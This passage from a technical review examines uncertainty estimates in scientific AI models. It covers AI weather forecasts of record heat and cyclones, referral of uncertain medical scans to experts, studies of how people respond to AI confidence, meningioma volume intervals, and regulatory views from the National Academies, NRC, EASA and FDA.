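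The calibration also depended on removing outliers. Kellner and colleagues dropped potassium, rubidium, strontium, caesium and barium because the potentials' 4.5 Å limit is too short for them, a rule that a user could apply in advance to a new material. They also dropped the lithium molecule, and carbon, vanadium and calcium for at least one property, because the predictions were overconfident, with small predicted uncertainties and large errors.

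In cross-validation on the remaining data, errors matched the predicted uncertainty for three of the four properties. For the binding energies of solids, errors were about twice the predicted uncertainty where that uncertainty was small. Removing overconfident cases makes the fit more stable, but it also makes these results look better than they would for new materials, because someone simulating an unmeasured alloy can't tell whether it would have been removed as an outlier.

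## Record-breaking weather as a test

The carbon study moved crystals steadily away from familiar spacings and measured how the error grew. Nobody can do that with the atmosphere, but local weather records provide a similar test. To forecast a record high, a model has to predict a temperature above any in its training data for that place. Two research groups tested AI weather models on such records in 2026 and came to opposite conclusions.

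### What counts as a record

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest ERA5 temperature from 1979 to 2017 for each land grid cell and calendar month, and counted any higher value in a test year as a heat record. They defined cold and wind records in the same way. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records outside Antarctica. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells.

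A local weather record is a milder test than an event with no precedent anywhere, because the model uses the same weights everywhere and its training data may include similar events from other regions. A temperature of 40°C may be unprecedented in one city and ordinary 500 km further south. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, reports that models can predict locally unprecedented events by learning from other regions. Zhang and colleagues themselves cite a study in which GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well.

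### The case against AI models

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. All four produce a single forecast. Over all days in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models at almost all lead times, with the widest gap in the first few days.

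The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Most of this error was bias, with forecasts too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. This tendency was much weaker in HRES, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues compare the AI models' behaviour to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number.

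Selecting cases by their outcome can make good forecasts look bad. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and added checks that avoid or reduce the problem. One check counts false alarms as well as missed records, and HRES did better on it. Another compares HRES with the operational version of GraphCast only where both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was again more accurate, although there were far fewer such cases.

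Their explanation is that AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas the equations of physics still hold in new conditions. They expect AI models that forecast a full distribution to have similar trouble, because those models learn from the same data.

### An average against a single run

Wessel and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the comparison was unfair. Models trained on squared error predict an average, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be 35, 36, 37, 38 or 39°C, and the record is 38.5°C. The average of these is 37°C, which is below the record, although there is a one in five chance of breaking it. A single run would show a new record one time in five, the right frequency. We should therefore expect a model that estimates the average well to forecast too few records.

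Averaging also produces errors that grow with the margin. In the earlier example, the outcome is Y = X + E, the forecaster knows only X, and the best forecast of the average is X. On days when the outcome is y, X averages y/2, so the forecast is too low on average by 1.5 when y is 3 and by 2 when y is 4. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore seem to have a soft cap.

But this argument doesn't explain why HRES was more accurate. If HRES were a random draw from the correct distribution, X + E′ with new noise E′, it would also average y/2 on those days. Its typical error at y = 3 would be 1.94, compared with 1.66 for the average forecast. HRES must have had some other advantage on records, such as better information, finer detail or a warm bias.

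Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of the heat records of 2022. They say this is because a single run does not shrink towards the average. But a random draw from a calibrated ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time. Resolution may be part of the reason. HRES ran on a 9 km grid and the ensemble on one of about 18 km until June 2023, and the reference for these records was HRES's own estimate of the current weather.

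The explanation that Zhang and colleagues prefer, a lack of similar values in the training data, can't be the whole reason. The operational GraphCast was fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2021, which include the test year, and it still did worse than HRES on the records of 2020. Wessel and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies, by Gneiting and others and by Biegert and others, that converted single forecasts into distributions with the best possible statistical correction. Afterwards, the AI forecasts carried more information about extremes than the physics-based ones. However, both studies fitted the correction to the same cases they scored.

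### Records in full distributions

The more important part of the reply is a test of models that forecast distributions. Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 (the public name of FGN) and the operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble, both in its raw form and after correction with EMOS, the statistical method described earlier. The test covered temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

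The first two columns of numbers in the table are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last gives the range over all lead times. The Brier score evaluates the forecast probability of breaking the record.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over raw ECMWF ensemble | Observed records divided by forecast number | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF ensemble, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
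| ECMWF ensemble with EMOS | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast, operational | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The last column is the most striking but the weakest evidence, because it covers only records that happened. EMOS does as well as WeatherNext 2 in that column mainly because it forecasts about 1.4 times as many records as occur. The other two columns also include days without records, and on those measures WeatherNext 2 is clearly better. Its probabilities add up to almost the right number of records, while the raw physics-based ensemble forecasts only about two records for every three that happen.

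EMOS also achieves more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement in the Brier score. A simple correction can therefore reduce much of the raw ensemble's weakness, and weather services normally apply such corrections before issuing a forecast.

On 19 July 2022, the temperature in London broke the local record and was higher than every member of the raw physics-based ensemble had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. GenCast still gave substantial probability to values near the actual temperature. In Brussels that day, the AI models at first forecast temperatures that were too high and corrected this closer to the date, while the physics-based ensemble was too cool throughout.

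*Beyond the record* (2026), from the same month, reaches a similar conclusion for a wider set of variables. It finds that AI systems that forecast distributions outperform leading physics-based systems for most of the variables and lead times it examines, even when conditions exceed local records. This contradicts the expectation that they would have the same difficulties as AI models that produce a single forecast.

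### How well the reply holds up

The results of Wessel and colleagues cover only one year, so a few large heatwaves could strongly influence them. They also cover only temperature, which is the easiest variable because it varies smoothly over space and time. The comparison uses the physics-based ensemble as it was in 2022, before ECMWF halved its grid spacing. The advantage also varied. For records in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes, GenCast improved on the raw ensemble's Brier score by only 1–2%, compared with 9–12% for WeatherNext 2.

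The AI models may have already seen some of the test year's data. Nath and colleagues report that the operational versions were fine-tuned on data from 2016 to 2022. If the models in the heat test were too, their fine-tuning data included some of the records, and the test partly measures memory. Repeating the test on 2024 and 2025 would remove this doubt.

The choice of reference matters even more. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the HRES analysis, ECMWF's estimate of the weather at the start of each HRES forecast. For 2022, this analysis contains 795,818 heat records and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The two references differ on most of the records found in either one.

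The AI models lost most of their advantage when scored against ERA5. Their Brier scores for records were better than the physics-based ensemble's at midday UTC but worse at midnight. Most of the lost advantage came from records that exist only in the HRES analysis, especially in mountains, where ERA5's coarser grid smooths out temperature differences. The two AI models had been fine-tuned on the HRES analysis and reproduced its local detail. An older GenCast trained only on ERA5 did the opposite in 2020, beating the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 and doing worst of all against the HRES analysis. Some of the apparent skill at forecasting records is therefore skill at reproducing a particular reference dataset.

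Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a better basis for judgement, although both references also use them as input. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The measured temperature was above every ensemble member's forecast for 50–52% of station records with the AI models and 62–63% with the physics-based ensemble. The AI models were still ahead, but by much less than in the main test, where the figures were 9–17% and 39–45%. All the models probably missed so many station records because a 25 km grid cell can't represent every hot valley or car park.

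A heatwave warning needs to cover nighttime temperatures as well as the hottest hour, because warm nights stop people's bodies from recovering. In *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), none of three AI models beat HRES at predicting the lowest temperature during heatwaves, although all three did better on marginal temperature events.

### Tropical cyclones

Cyclones are a harder test than heat because the damage depends on both the storm's path and the strength of its winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN and the operational GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the storms of 2025, after the upgrade to the ensemble's grid. They turned each ensemble's storm positions into a probability map and scored how much probability it gave to the true position. FGN did better than ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms they could score,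 and GenCast did better on 78%.

The forecasts of strength were worse. Both AI models underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The spread of winds was too narrow in the AI ensembles and too wide in the physics-based one. A harbour master could have relied on FGN for the probable track and still prepared for too weak a storm.

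The weak winds look like the soft cap, but they may also come from ERA5, which itself underestimates the winds in cyclones. Even after the AI models were fine-tuned on the HRES analysis, their storms were closer in strength to ERA5's than to those in the analysis. The models may have accurately learned ERA5's error. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a resemblance to the training data doesn't prove that the data caused the problem. The AI models did reproduce the relation between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the HRES analysis.

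The study included only storms that reached hurricane strength, so it does not measure false alarms. It scored position only in the ensemble members where a tracking program found the storm, which were 79% for FGN and 66% for the physics-based ensemble. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles tested, though TCBench covered different models and seasons. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) states that WeatherNext can give an extra day of warning. The company has released the model, so outside researchers can check this claim.

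### Rainfall and perturbed models

Nath and colleagues applied the same statistical correction to every model and found a smaller advantage for African rainfall. At the median location, FGN and GraphCast had about 5% better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble. This median excludes locations where the difference was not statistically significant, so the typical gain across the continent is probably smaller. In dry areas above 2,000 m, the physics-based model did better on two of the three rainfall datasets, probably because its finer grid represents mountains better.

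The overall result also depended on the dataset. Over the whole continent, one dataset showed a clear advantage for the AI models and another showed no significant difference. On the third, every model except GraphCast did worse than forecasting the usual rainfall for the place and season. Nath and colleagues did not score extreme rainfall separately, so their study provides little evidence about record-breaking rainfall. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, funded the work but had no role in its design or analysis.

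Running a single-forecast model many times from slightly altered starting conditions takes less computing and still gives a distribution. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this with GraphCast, FuXi and SFNO, using four ways of altering the starting conditions and 50 runs for each. They scored how well the ensembles separated extreme days from others in August 2022, when floods hit Pakistan and a heatwave hit China, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

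For extreme heat in China one day ahead, the best GraphCast ensemble scored 0.94, and AIFS-ENS, the ECMWF model trained to produce a distribution, scored 0.96. GraphCast was significantly better than the physics-based ensemble up to six days ahead. Rainfall in Pakistan was harder to predict. FuXi's score fell from 0.83 to 0.32 as the lead time increased, and SFNO's stayed below 0.44.

Ensembles made by altering the starting conditions always scored better than the single forecast. Part of this gain is automatic, because a single forecast can only give a yes or no, while 50 runs can rank days by risk. The score also measures only ranking, not calibration. Averaged over the world, these ensembles still scored worse than both AIFS-ENS and the physics-based ensemble. The choice of model mattered much more than the method of altering the starting conditions, and simple random noise worked about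 as well as methods that require extra runs.

These results fit the argument that a single AI forecast leaves out much of what the model can predict about extremes. They also suggest that training the model to produce a spread of forecasts works better than adding the spread afterwards.

### What would settle the dispute

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Zhang and colleagues also say that single-forecast AI models predict an average and smooth out sharp peaks. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may be limited in how far they can extrapolate. They claim only that these limits don't currently make the models' probabilities of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. The evidence supports that claim, though less strongly at stations than on the main grid. The AI models' forecasts of cyclone wind strength are still worse.

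It is not yet known whether the good probabilities depend on similar events in the training data. Wessel and colleagues propose testing this by removing extreme events from the data and retraining. Sun and others did this in 2025 with an older model, FourCastNet, and found that it forecast strong cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms. A similar test for heat could train one copy of FGN without the hottest days in Europe and another without comparable days anywhere. If only the second copy underestimated European records, the model would be relying on examples from other regions, and its forecasts would become doubtful once the heat exceeded anything on Earth in the training period.

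Researchers could run an easier test on existing forecasts. They would set thresholds at 1, 2 and 3°C above each local record and compare how often the temperature passed each threshold with how often the forecasts implied it would. With a soft cap, the ratio of observed to forecast events would rise steadily above 1 as the threshold rose. The test includes every day, so a perfect forecast would pass.

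Real records that far above the old ones are rare, so Wessel and colleagues also suggest using climate simulations, which can produce many physically plausible extremes that have never been observed. The simulation's own outcome would serve as the truth, which would avoid the disagreement between ERA5 and the HRES analysis. However, the simulated heatwaves might not behave like real ones.

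## Using uncertainty estimates in decisions and approval

A calibrated probability of record heat helps a city only if the city has decided at what probability it will open cooling centres. Someone has to decide what to do at each level of uncertainty, and regulators increasingly want to see that plan before a model goes into use.

### From an estimate to an action

The simplest plan is a threshold, such as the cost-loss rule of protecting when the probability exceeds C/L. A user who has time can also pay for more information. With a protection cost of 1 and a loss of 10, a perfect test would let the user protect only when the event is really coming, which costs p on average. The test is therefore worth

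min(1, 10p) − p

This is 0.8 at a probability of 20%, but only 0.09 at 1% and 0.1 at 90%. A test that costs 0.5 is worth running in the first case but not in the other two, where the result would rarely change the decision. Real tests make mistakes, so they are worth less. Jia and colleagues' rule for choosing which cars need a full airflow simulation follows similar reasoning.

An automatic controller may have no time for a test or a second opinion, so it needs a fallback. The National Academies' *Foundation Model Challenges* (2025), a chapter in a report on foundation models for the US Department of Energy, recommends pairing detectors of unfamiliar inputs with safe responses. The controller might hold its last good output or hand over to a certified conventional controller. Holding the last output makes sense only if the controlled process changes little during recovery.

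In medicine the usual fallback is a person, whose time is limited.

### Referring cases to experts

Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 scans, and its experts have time to read 200 of them. The model is wrong on 9% of the scans and the experts on 5%. For each scan, the model states its chance of being wrong, and these figures are calibrated:

| Stated chance of error | Scans | Model errors |
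|---|---|---|
| 1% | 600 | 6 |
| 12% | 250 | 30 |
| 36% | 150 | 54 |

The experts read the 150 least certain scans and 50 from the middle group. The model makes 30 errors on the 800 scans it keeps, and the experts make 10 on theirs, so the total falls from 90 to 40. If the hospital picked the 200 scans at random, the total would be 82. A risk-coverage curve would show the model's 30 errors but not the experts' 10. The experts could make more errors than that, because scans a model is uncertain about are often hard for people too. If they got 20% of the referred scans wrong, the total would be 70.

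Now suppose the model is overconfident and states half the true chance of error. The order of the scans stays the same, so experts who simply take the 200 least certain ones still end up with 40 errors. The result changes if the hospital uses a threshold. If an expert reading costs 1 and an error costs 50, it should refer a scan when the model's chance of error p satisfies

p > 0.05 + 1/50 = 0.07

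where 0.05 is the experts' own error rate. With calibrated figures, 400 scans qualify, and the hospital learns that it needs twice as much expert time as it has. With the halved figures, the middle group appears to have a 6% chance of error and stays with the model. Only 150 scans go to the experts, who have time to spare, and about 44 errors remain. The stated figures imply about 26, which is the number the hospital would actually get if experts read all 400.

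Overconfidence about one kind of scan does more harm, because it changes the order of the scans. Suppose 60 of the 600 "safe" scans come from a new scanner, and the model gets 30% of these wrong while its estimated error rate for them is still 1%. No expert reads them, so the total with 200 readings rises from 40 to about 57. A familiarity score that picked out the 60 scans would reduce the total to about 49 with the same expert time.

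Without such a score, the hospital can have experts read a random 30 of the 600 confident scans in every batch of 1,000. They would find about one error per batch instead of the expected 0.3, which is weak evidence of a problem. After ten batches they would have found about 12 errors instead of 3, and the problem would be clear. The hospital would never find it if experts read only the uncertain scans.

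### How people respond to stated confidence

Many systems show a person the model's answer with some indication of its reliability, and the person decides. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several such indications in an experiment with 272 US adults recruited online. Each participant judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and job. The AI's suggestion was right for 32 of the 40.

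One group saw the AI's confidence in each answer. Another saw how often the AI was right about similar people, whom a second model had grouped by learning where the AI tended to make mistakes.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

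Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Stating the overall accuracy made no clear difference, which is unsurprising because the same number applies to every case and so can't be used to identify which answers to doubt. A study of loan decisions by He and Buijsman had similar results. Explaining the system's accuracy through familiar analogies was not enough to make people rely on the system appropriately, possibly because they overestimated their own ability.

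The gains are small, however. Anyone who copied every AI answer would have scored 80%, and even the best group got only one more question in 40 right than that. The similar-cases group scored 1.9 points higher than the group that saw only the overall accuracy, but the standard error of such a difference is about 1.7 points, so taken alone, this result could easily be due to chance.

Both kinds of case-by-case information also sometimes did harm. Behzad and colleagues chose the test cases so that half of the AI's errors came with misleadingly high figures. Participants who saw the figures accepted these wrong answers more often than participants who saw only the AI's answers, but they accepted wrong answers with low figures less often.

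*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by the same researchers and a hospital co-author, applies these results to doctors. It describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original results don't support this. People who saw these accuracy figures followed confident errors slightly less than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference was not significant, and both groups followed them more than people who saw neither. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, and trained radiologists may respond differently.

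Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, let them answer, then showed them advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence. The advice was right half the time. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the confidence matched the advice's correctness (high when right, low when wrong), but by only 2 points when it didn't. People tended to accept wrong advice given with high confidence and reject right advice given with low confidence.

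Fregosi and colleagues call these two conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but their usage differs from the definition given earlier. A calibrated model is still wrong on one in five of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence, whereas their "calibrated" advice was never wrong when confidence was high. The experiment shows how much people gain when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. A developer who improves only average calibration, as with some of the language models described earlier, should not expect a gain of 20 points.

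There is less evidence about professionals. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), Dreslin and Baweja (2025) reviewed research relevant to analysts who assess security threats. They conclude that it is still unclear how analysts interpret uncertainty from foundation models, or whether this information leads them to rely on the models appropriately. In one study they cite, intelligence analysts were slightly more sensitive to probabilities in words than to pictures of uncertainty, but used every format inconsistently. In another, medical experts reviewed more of the cases on which experts were likely to disagree when an assistant pointed those cases out. A third found that people relied more on AI in complex, uncertain tasks, but that their reliance was less appropriate.

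Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them model outputs that present uncertainty in different ways, but had not begun as of their July 2025 report. Interviews would show which displays analysts prefer, but people can prefer a display that doesn't improve their decisions, so Dreslin and Baweja suggest running a controlled experiment later.

### Measuring brain tumours

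Doctors who monitor meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumour, need to know whether a tumour has grown or the measurement has merely varied. *Segmenting with Confidence* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, University of California, San Francisco) describes an ensemble of networks that outlines the tumour on an MRI scan and gives a 95% interval for its volume. For each small piece of the image, every network estimates a range of probabilities that it is tumour, instead of a single probability. These were specialized networks trained on 1,655 scans, not an adapted foundation model.

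The intervals contained the volume measured by a neuroradiologist in 93% of 68 test scans, compared with 87% for an ensemble of five networks with the same design and 66–72% for Monte Carlo dropout. The gain from mixing designs is consistent with the evidence from interatomic potentials, but the difference between 93% and 87% is only about four scans.

A test on 353 patients at Duke University provides only limited support because it measured how well the outlines overlapped with the reference outlines, not whether the intervals contained the true volume. It also used the ensemble with a single design. The accuracy of the outlines therefore carried over to a second hospital, but nobody yet knows whether the coverage did. According to *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis*, a UCSF news release on the version published in July 2026, future studies need data from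 several centres and outlines from several experts. Outlines from several experts matter because experts disagree about where some tumours end.

Reading growth from two intervals also takes some care. Suppose one scan gives 4.0 ± 0.4 cm³ and the next gives 4.7 ± 0.5 cm³. The intervals overlap, so a doctor might conclude that nothing has changed. But if the errors are independent and roughly normal, the 95% interval for the growth is

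0.7 ± √(0.4² + 0.5²) = 0.7 ± 0.64

which excludes zero. If the model misjudges the same stretch of tumour border on both scans, part of the error cancels and the growth is more certain still. If scar tissue from an operation confuses it on only one of them, the growth may not be real. A good interval for volume therefore doesn't guarantee a good interval for growth, which is what determines treatment.

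None of this work tested whether doctors make better decisions with the intervals. That may change, since UCSF's *Clinical Deployment of AI Platform for Real-World Meningioma Surveillance* describes a plan to use the tool in routine care, where it would give a confidence estimate for each measurement and radiologists would still review the results.

### Uncertainty that may not fit into numbers

In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the uncertainty professionals face can't be expressed as probabilities. Their main example is a patient who often visits a doctor with vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse. A model could assign a probability to each possible illness, but the doctor also has to decide whether to ask about abuse directly, given the risks of disclosure, and what to write in the record.

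Delacroix and colleagues call this second kind of uncertainty hermeneutic, meaning that a situation has several legitimate interpretations. Unlike epistemic uncertainty, it would remain however much data people collected, because what counts as appropriate care depends on changing values and professional norms. They also worry that a percentage focuses a doctor on particular variables, whereas this kind of uncertainty should lead the doctor to look more widely. If systems express only the uncertainty they can quantify, doctors may gradually lose the ability to notice other kinds.

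They propose a system that would suggest the doctor consider allowing more time for the patient's own account, but would not offer a diagnosis. Doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would decide together when these suggestions appear and how to word them.

A defender of probabilities could reply that decision theory separates facts from values, since probabilities describe the world and losses describe what people care about. This answers part of the objection, but the decision still depends heavily on the losses, which calibration data cannot determine. In the referral example, an error counted as much as 50 readings. If it counted as much as only 10, the threshold would be 15%, and the 250 patients in the middle group would no longer qualify for an expert's opinion.

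An experiment could test the claim that numbers weaken professional judgement, but Delacroix and colleagues support it only with examples. Their prompts would also need a threshold for when to appear, even if nobody writes it down, because someone would have to decide how many unnecessary prompts are acceptable in return for noticing one more case of abuse. Their argument is a convincing reason not to base a decision on a percentage alone, but a much less convincing reason to leave the percentage out.

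### The National Academies on approval

Before engineers rely on a conventional simulation, they test whether the code solves its equations correctly (verification), test whether the results match reality (validation), and quantify the uncertainty in those results. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that equivalent methods "do not exist for, or map directly onto" foundation models.

Testers can verify a reactor simulation by comparing its output with a correct solution of the equations its code is supposed to solve, but a foundation model has only learned weights and no such equations. They can still check particular requirements, such as whether the model conserves energy or whether its answer changes when the same object is divided into a different grid. Verification is also harder because random elements in training and differences between computers can change the output, and because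 companies may withhold the weights that outside testers need.

Validation is also harder when operators act on the predictions. Suppose the operators of a plant have always raised the coolant flow when the temperature rose. A model trained on their records may learn that high flow goes with high temperature and predict that raising the flow heats the plant. Its intervals could have perfect coverage on past records but miss the true temperature as soon as someone uses the model to choose the flow. The National Academies therefore want tests that deliberately change the controls, first in simulators and then with the model connected to a controller.

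They propose different evidence for different uses:

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Exploratory science | Reproducible results and checks against physical laws |
| Regulatory decisions | Full records of data and training, outputs that stay within set tolerances, and calibrated uncertainty with coverage guarantees |
| Real-time control | Guaranteed response times, proven stability with the controller connected, and a documented way to fail safely |

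A model meant for control would go through trials in stages, first with a detailed simulator, then on the actual control hardware, and then in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and its outputs are recorded but not used. The developers would set the pass criteria in advance. The model would have to qualify again after any change to the data, model, controller or operating conditions. A model that failed in some conditions would return to an advisory role or to shadow mode instead of being scrapped.

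For now, the National Academies consider foundation models suitable for exploration, fast approximations of simulations and advice. They would not use these models for control, protection or licensing until suitable assurance methods exist. They also expect AI to increase the need for physical experiments, because simulations can't provide the final proof.

This advice seems right for rare, severe failures, because shadow trials provide evidence slowly. If a model handles n independent situations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 situations without a failure. Those situations also have to resemble the ones that matter, so a year of uneventful operation provides little evidence about how the model would perform in an emergency. If the developer updates the model every few months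 and each update requires a new trial, the count may never reach 30,000.

The call for coverage guarantees in regulatory use is hard to satisfy because conformal prediction needs a calibration set that resembles the new cases. For a new reactor design, there may be almost no such data.

### What regulators require

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has not written separate rules for AI, and the current version of its page on the technology, *Super Intelligence* (November 2026), sets no requirement for uncertainty estimates. According to the NRC, a review published in October 2024 examined its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found them generally sufficient, though some areas would benefit from clarification. The term "super intelligence", according to the page, follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 and refers to the same systems as the earlier term.

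The NRC has also published principles with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators. MeriTalk reports that the principles call for continuous monitoring, a modular approach, data integrity and clear documentation.

The NRC's finding and the National Academies' conclusion can both be true. A rule that requires adequate evidence of safety applies to any technology, even if nobody yet knows how to produce that evidence for it. In practice, the applicant has to work out how.

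The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone into more detail. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), which it presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, the agency asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain under normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. The operator should also watch for changes in the data after deployment. The agency warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, which fits the results of the human studies.

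The paper sets no numerical standard for uncertainty, such as a required coverage or calibration error. EASA published more detailed specifications in November 2025, but only as a proposal. It does apply its earlier concept papers to certification projects, through special conditions. EASA had already addressed uncertainty in *CoDANN II*, a report written with the company Daedalean. The report's safety assessment includes sections on unfamiliar inputs and on validating uncertainty estimates.

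Under one of EASA's principles, a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, which could make approval much easier. An engineer who uses a fast model to choose among a thousand wing shapes relies on it much less if they then check the chosen shape by established methods. If the model's uncertainty estimates are wrong, an engineer who does this check may miss a better wing, but one who skips it may approve an unsafe wing.

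The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI in medical devices in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the guidance as spanning a product's whole life, including its data, risks and user interface. FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower-priority part of its publishing plans. Such guidance gives recommendations, so even the final version would not require manufacturers to reach a particular coverage.

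FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI device in advance and make them later without a new application. This is more flexible than the National Academies' advice to requalify after every change. Recalibration at each hospital seems well suited to such a plan, since it restored coverage when Mehrtens and colleagues moved tumour detectors to new clinics. Replacing the underlying model would be much harder to justify in advance.

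Software that supports a doctor's decisions can be exempt from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, according to FDA, doctors may not be able to do this when a decision is time-critical, a term the agency has not defined. Even when there is plenty of time, a confidence score may not satisfy the condition, because a doctor can use "80% likely" to judge how much to trust a recommendation but not to review its basis.

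The methods meet some of these demands much better than others. A developer can measure coverage within a declared domain, and separately for each large group of patients or type of flight. Familiarity scores can help monitor for changes after deployment, although they raise false alarms and miss some cases. Edge cases are the main difficulty, because regulators want evidence about them but calibration data contain few. Models can also be confidently wrong about edge cases, as some interatomic potentials were. An applicant can make the evidence sound by narrowing the declared domain until the data cover it, but the operator then needs another method for everything outside that domain.
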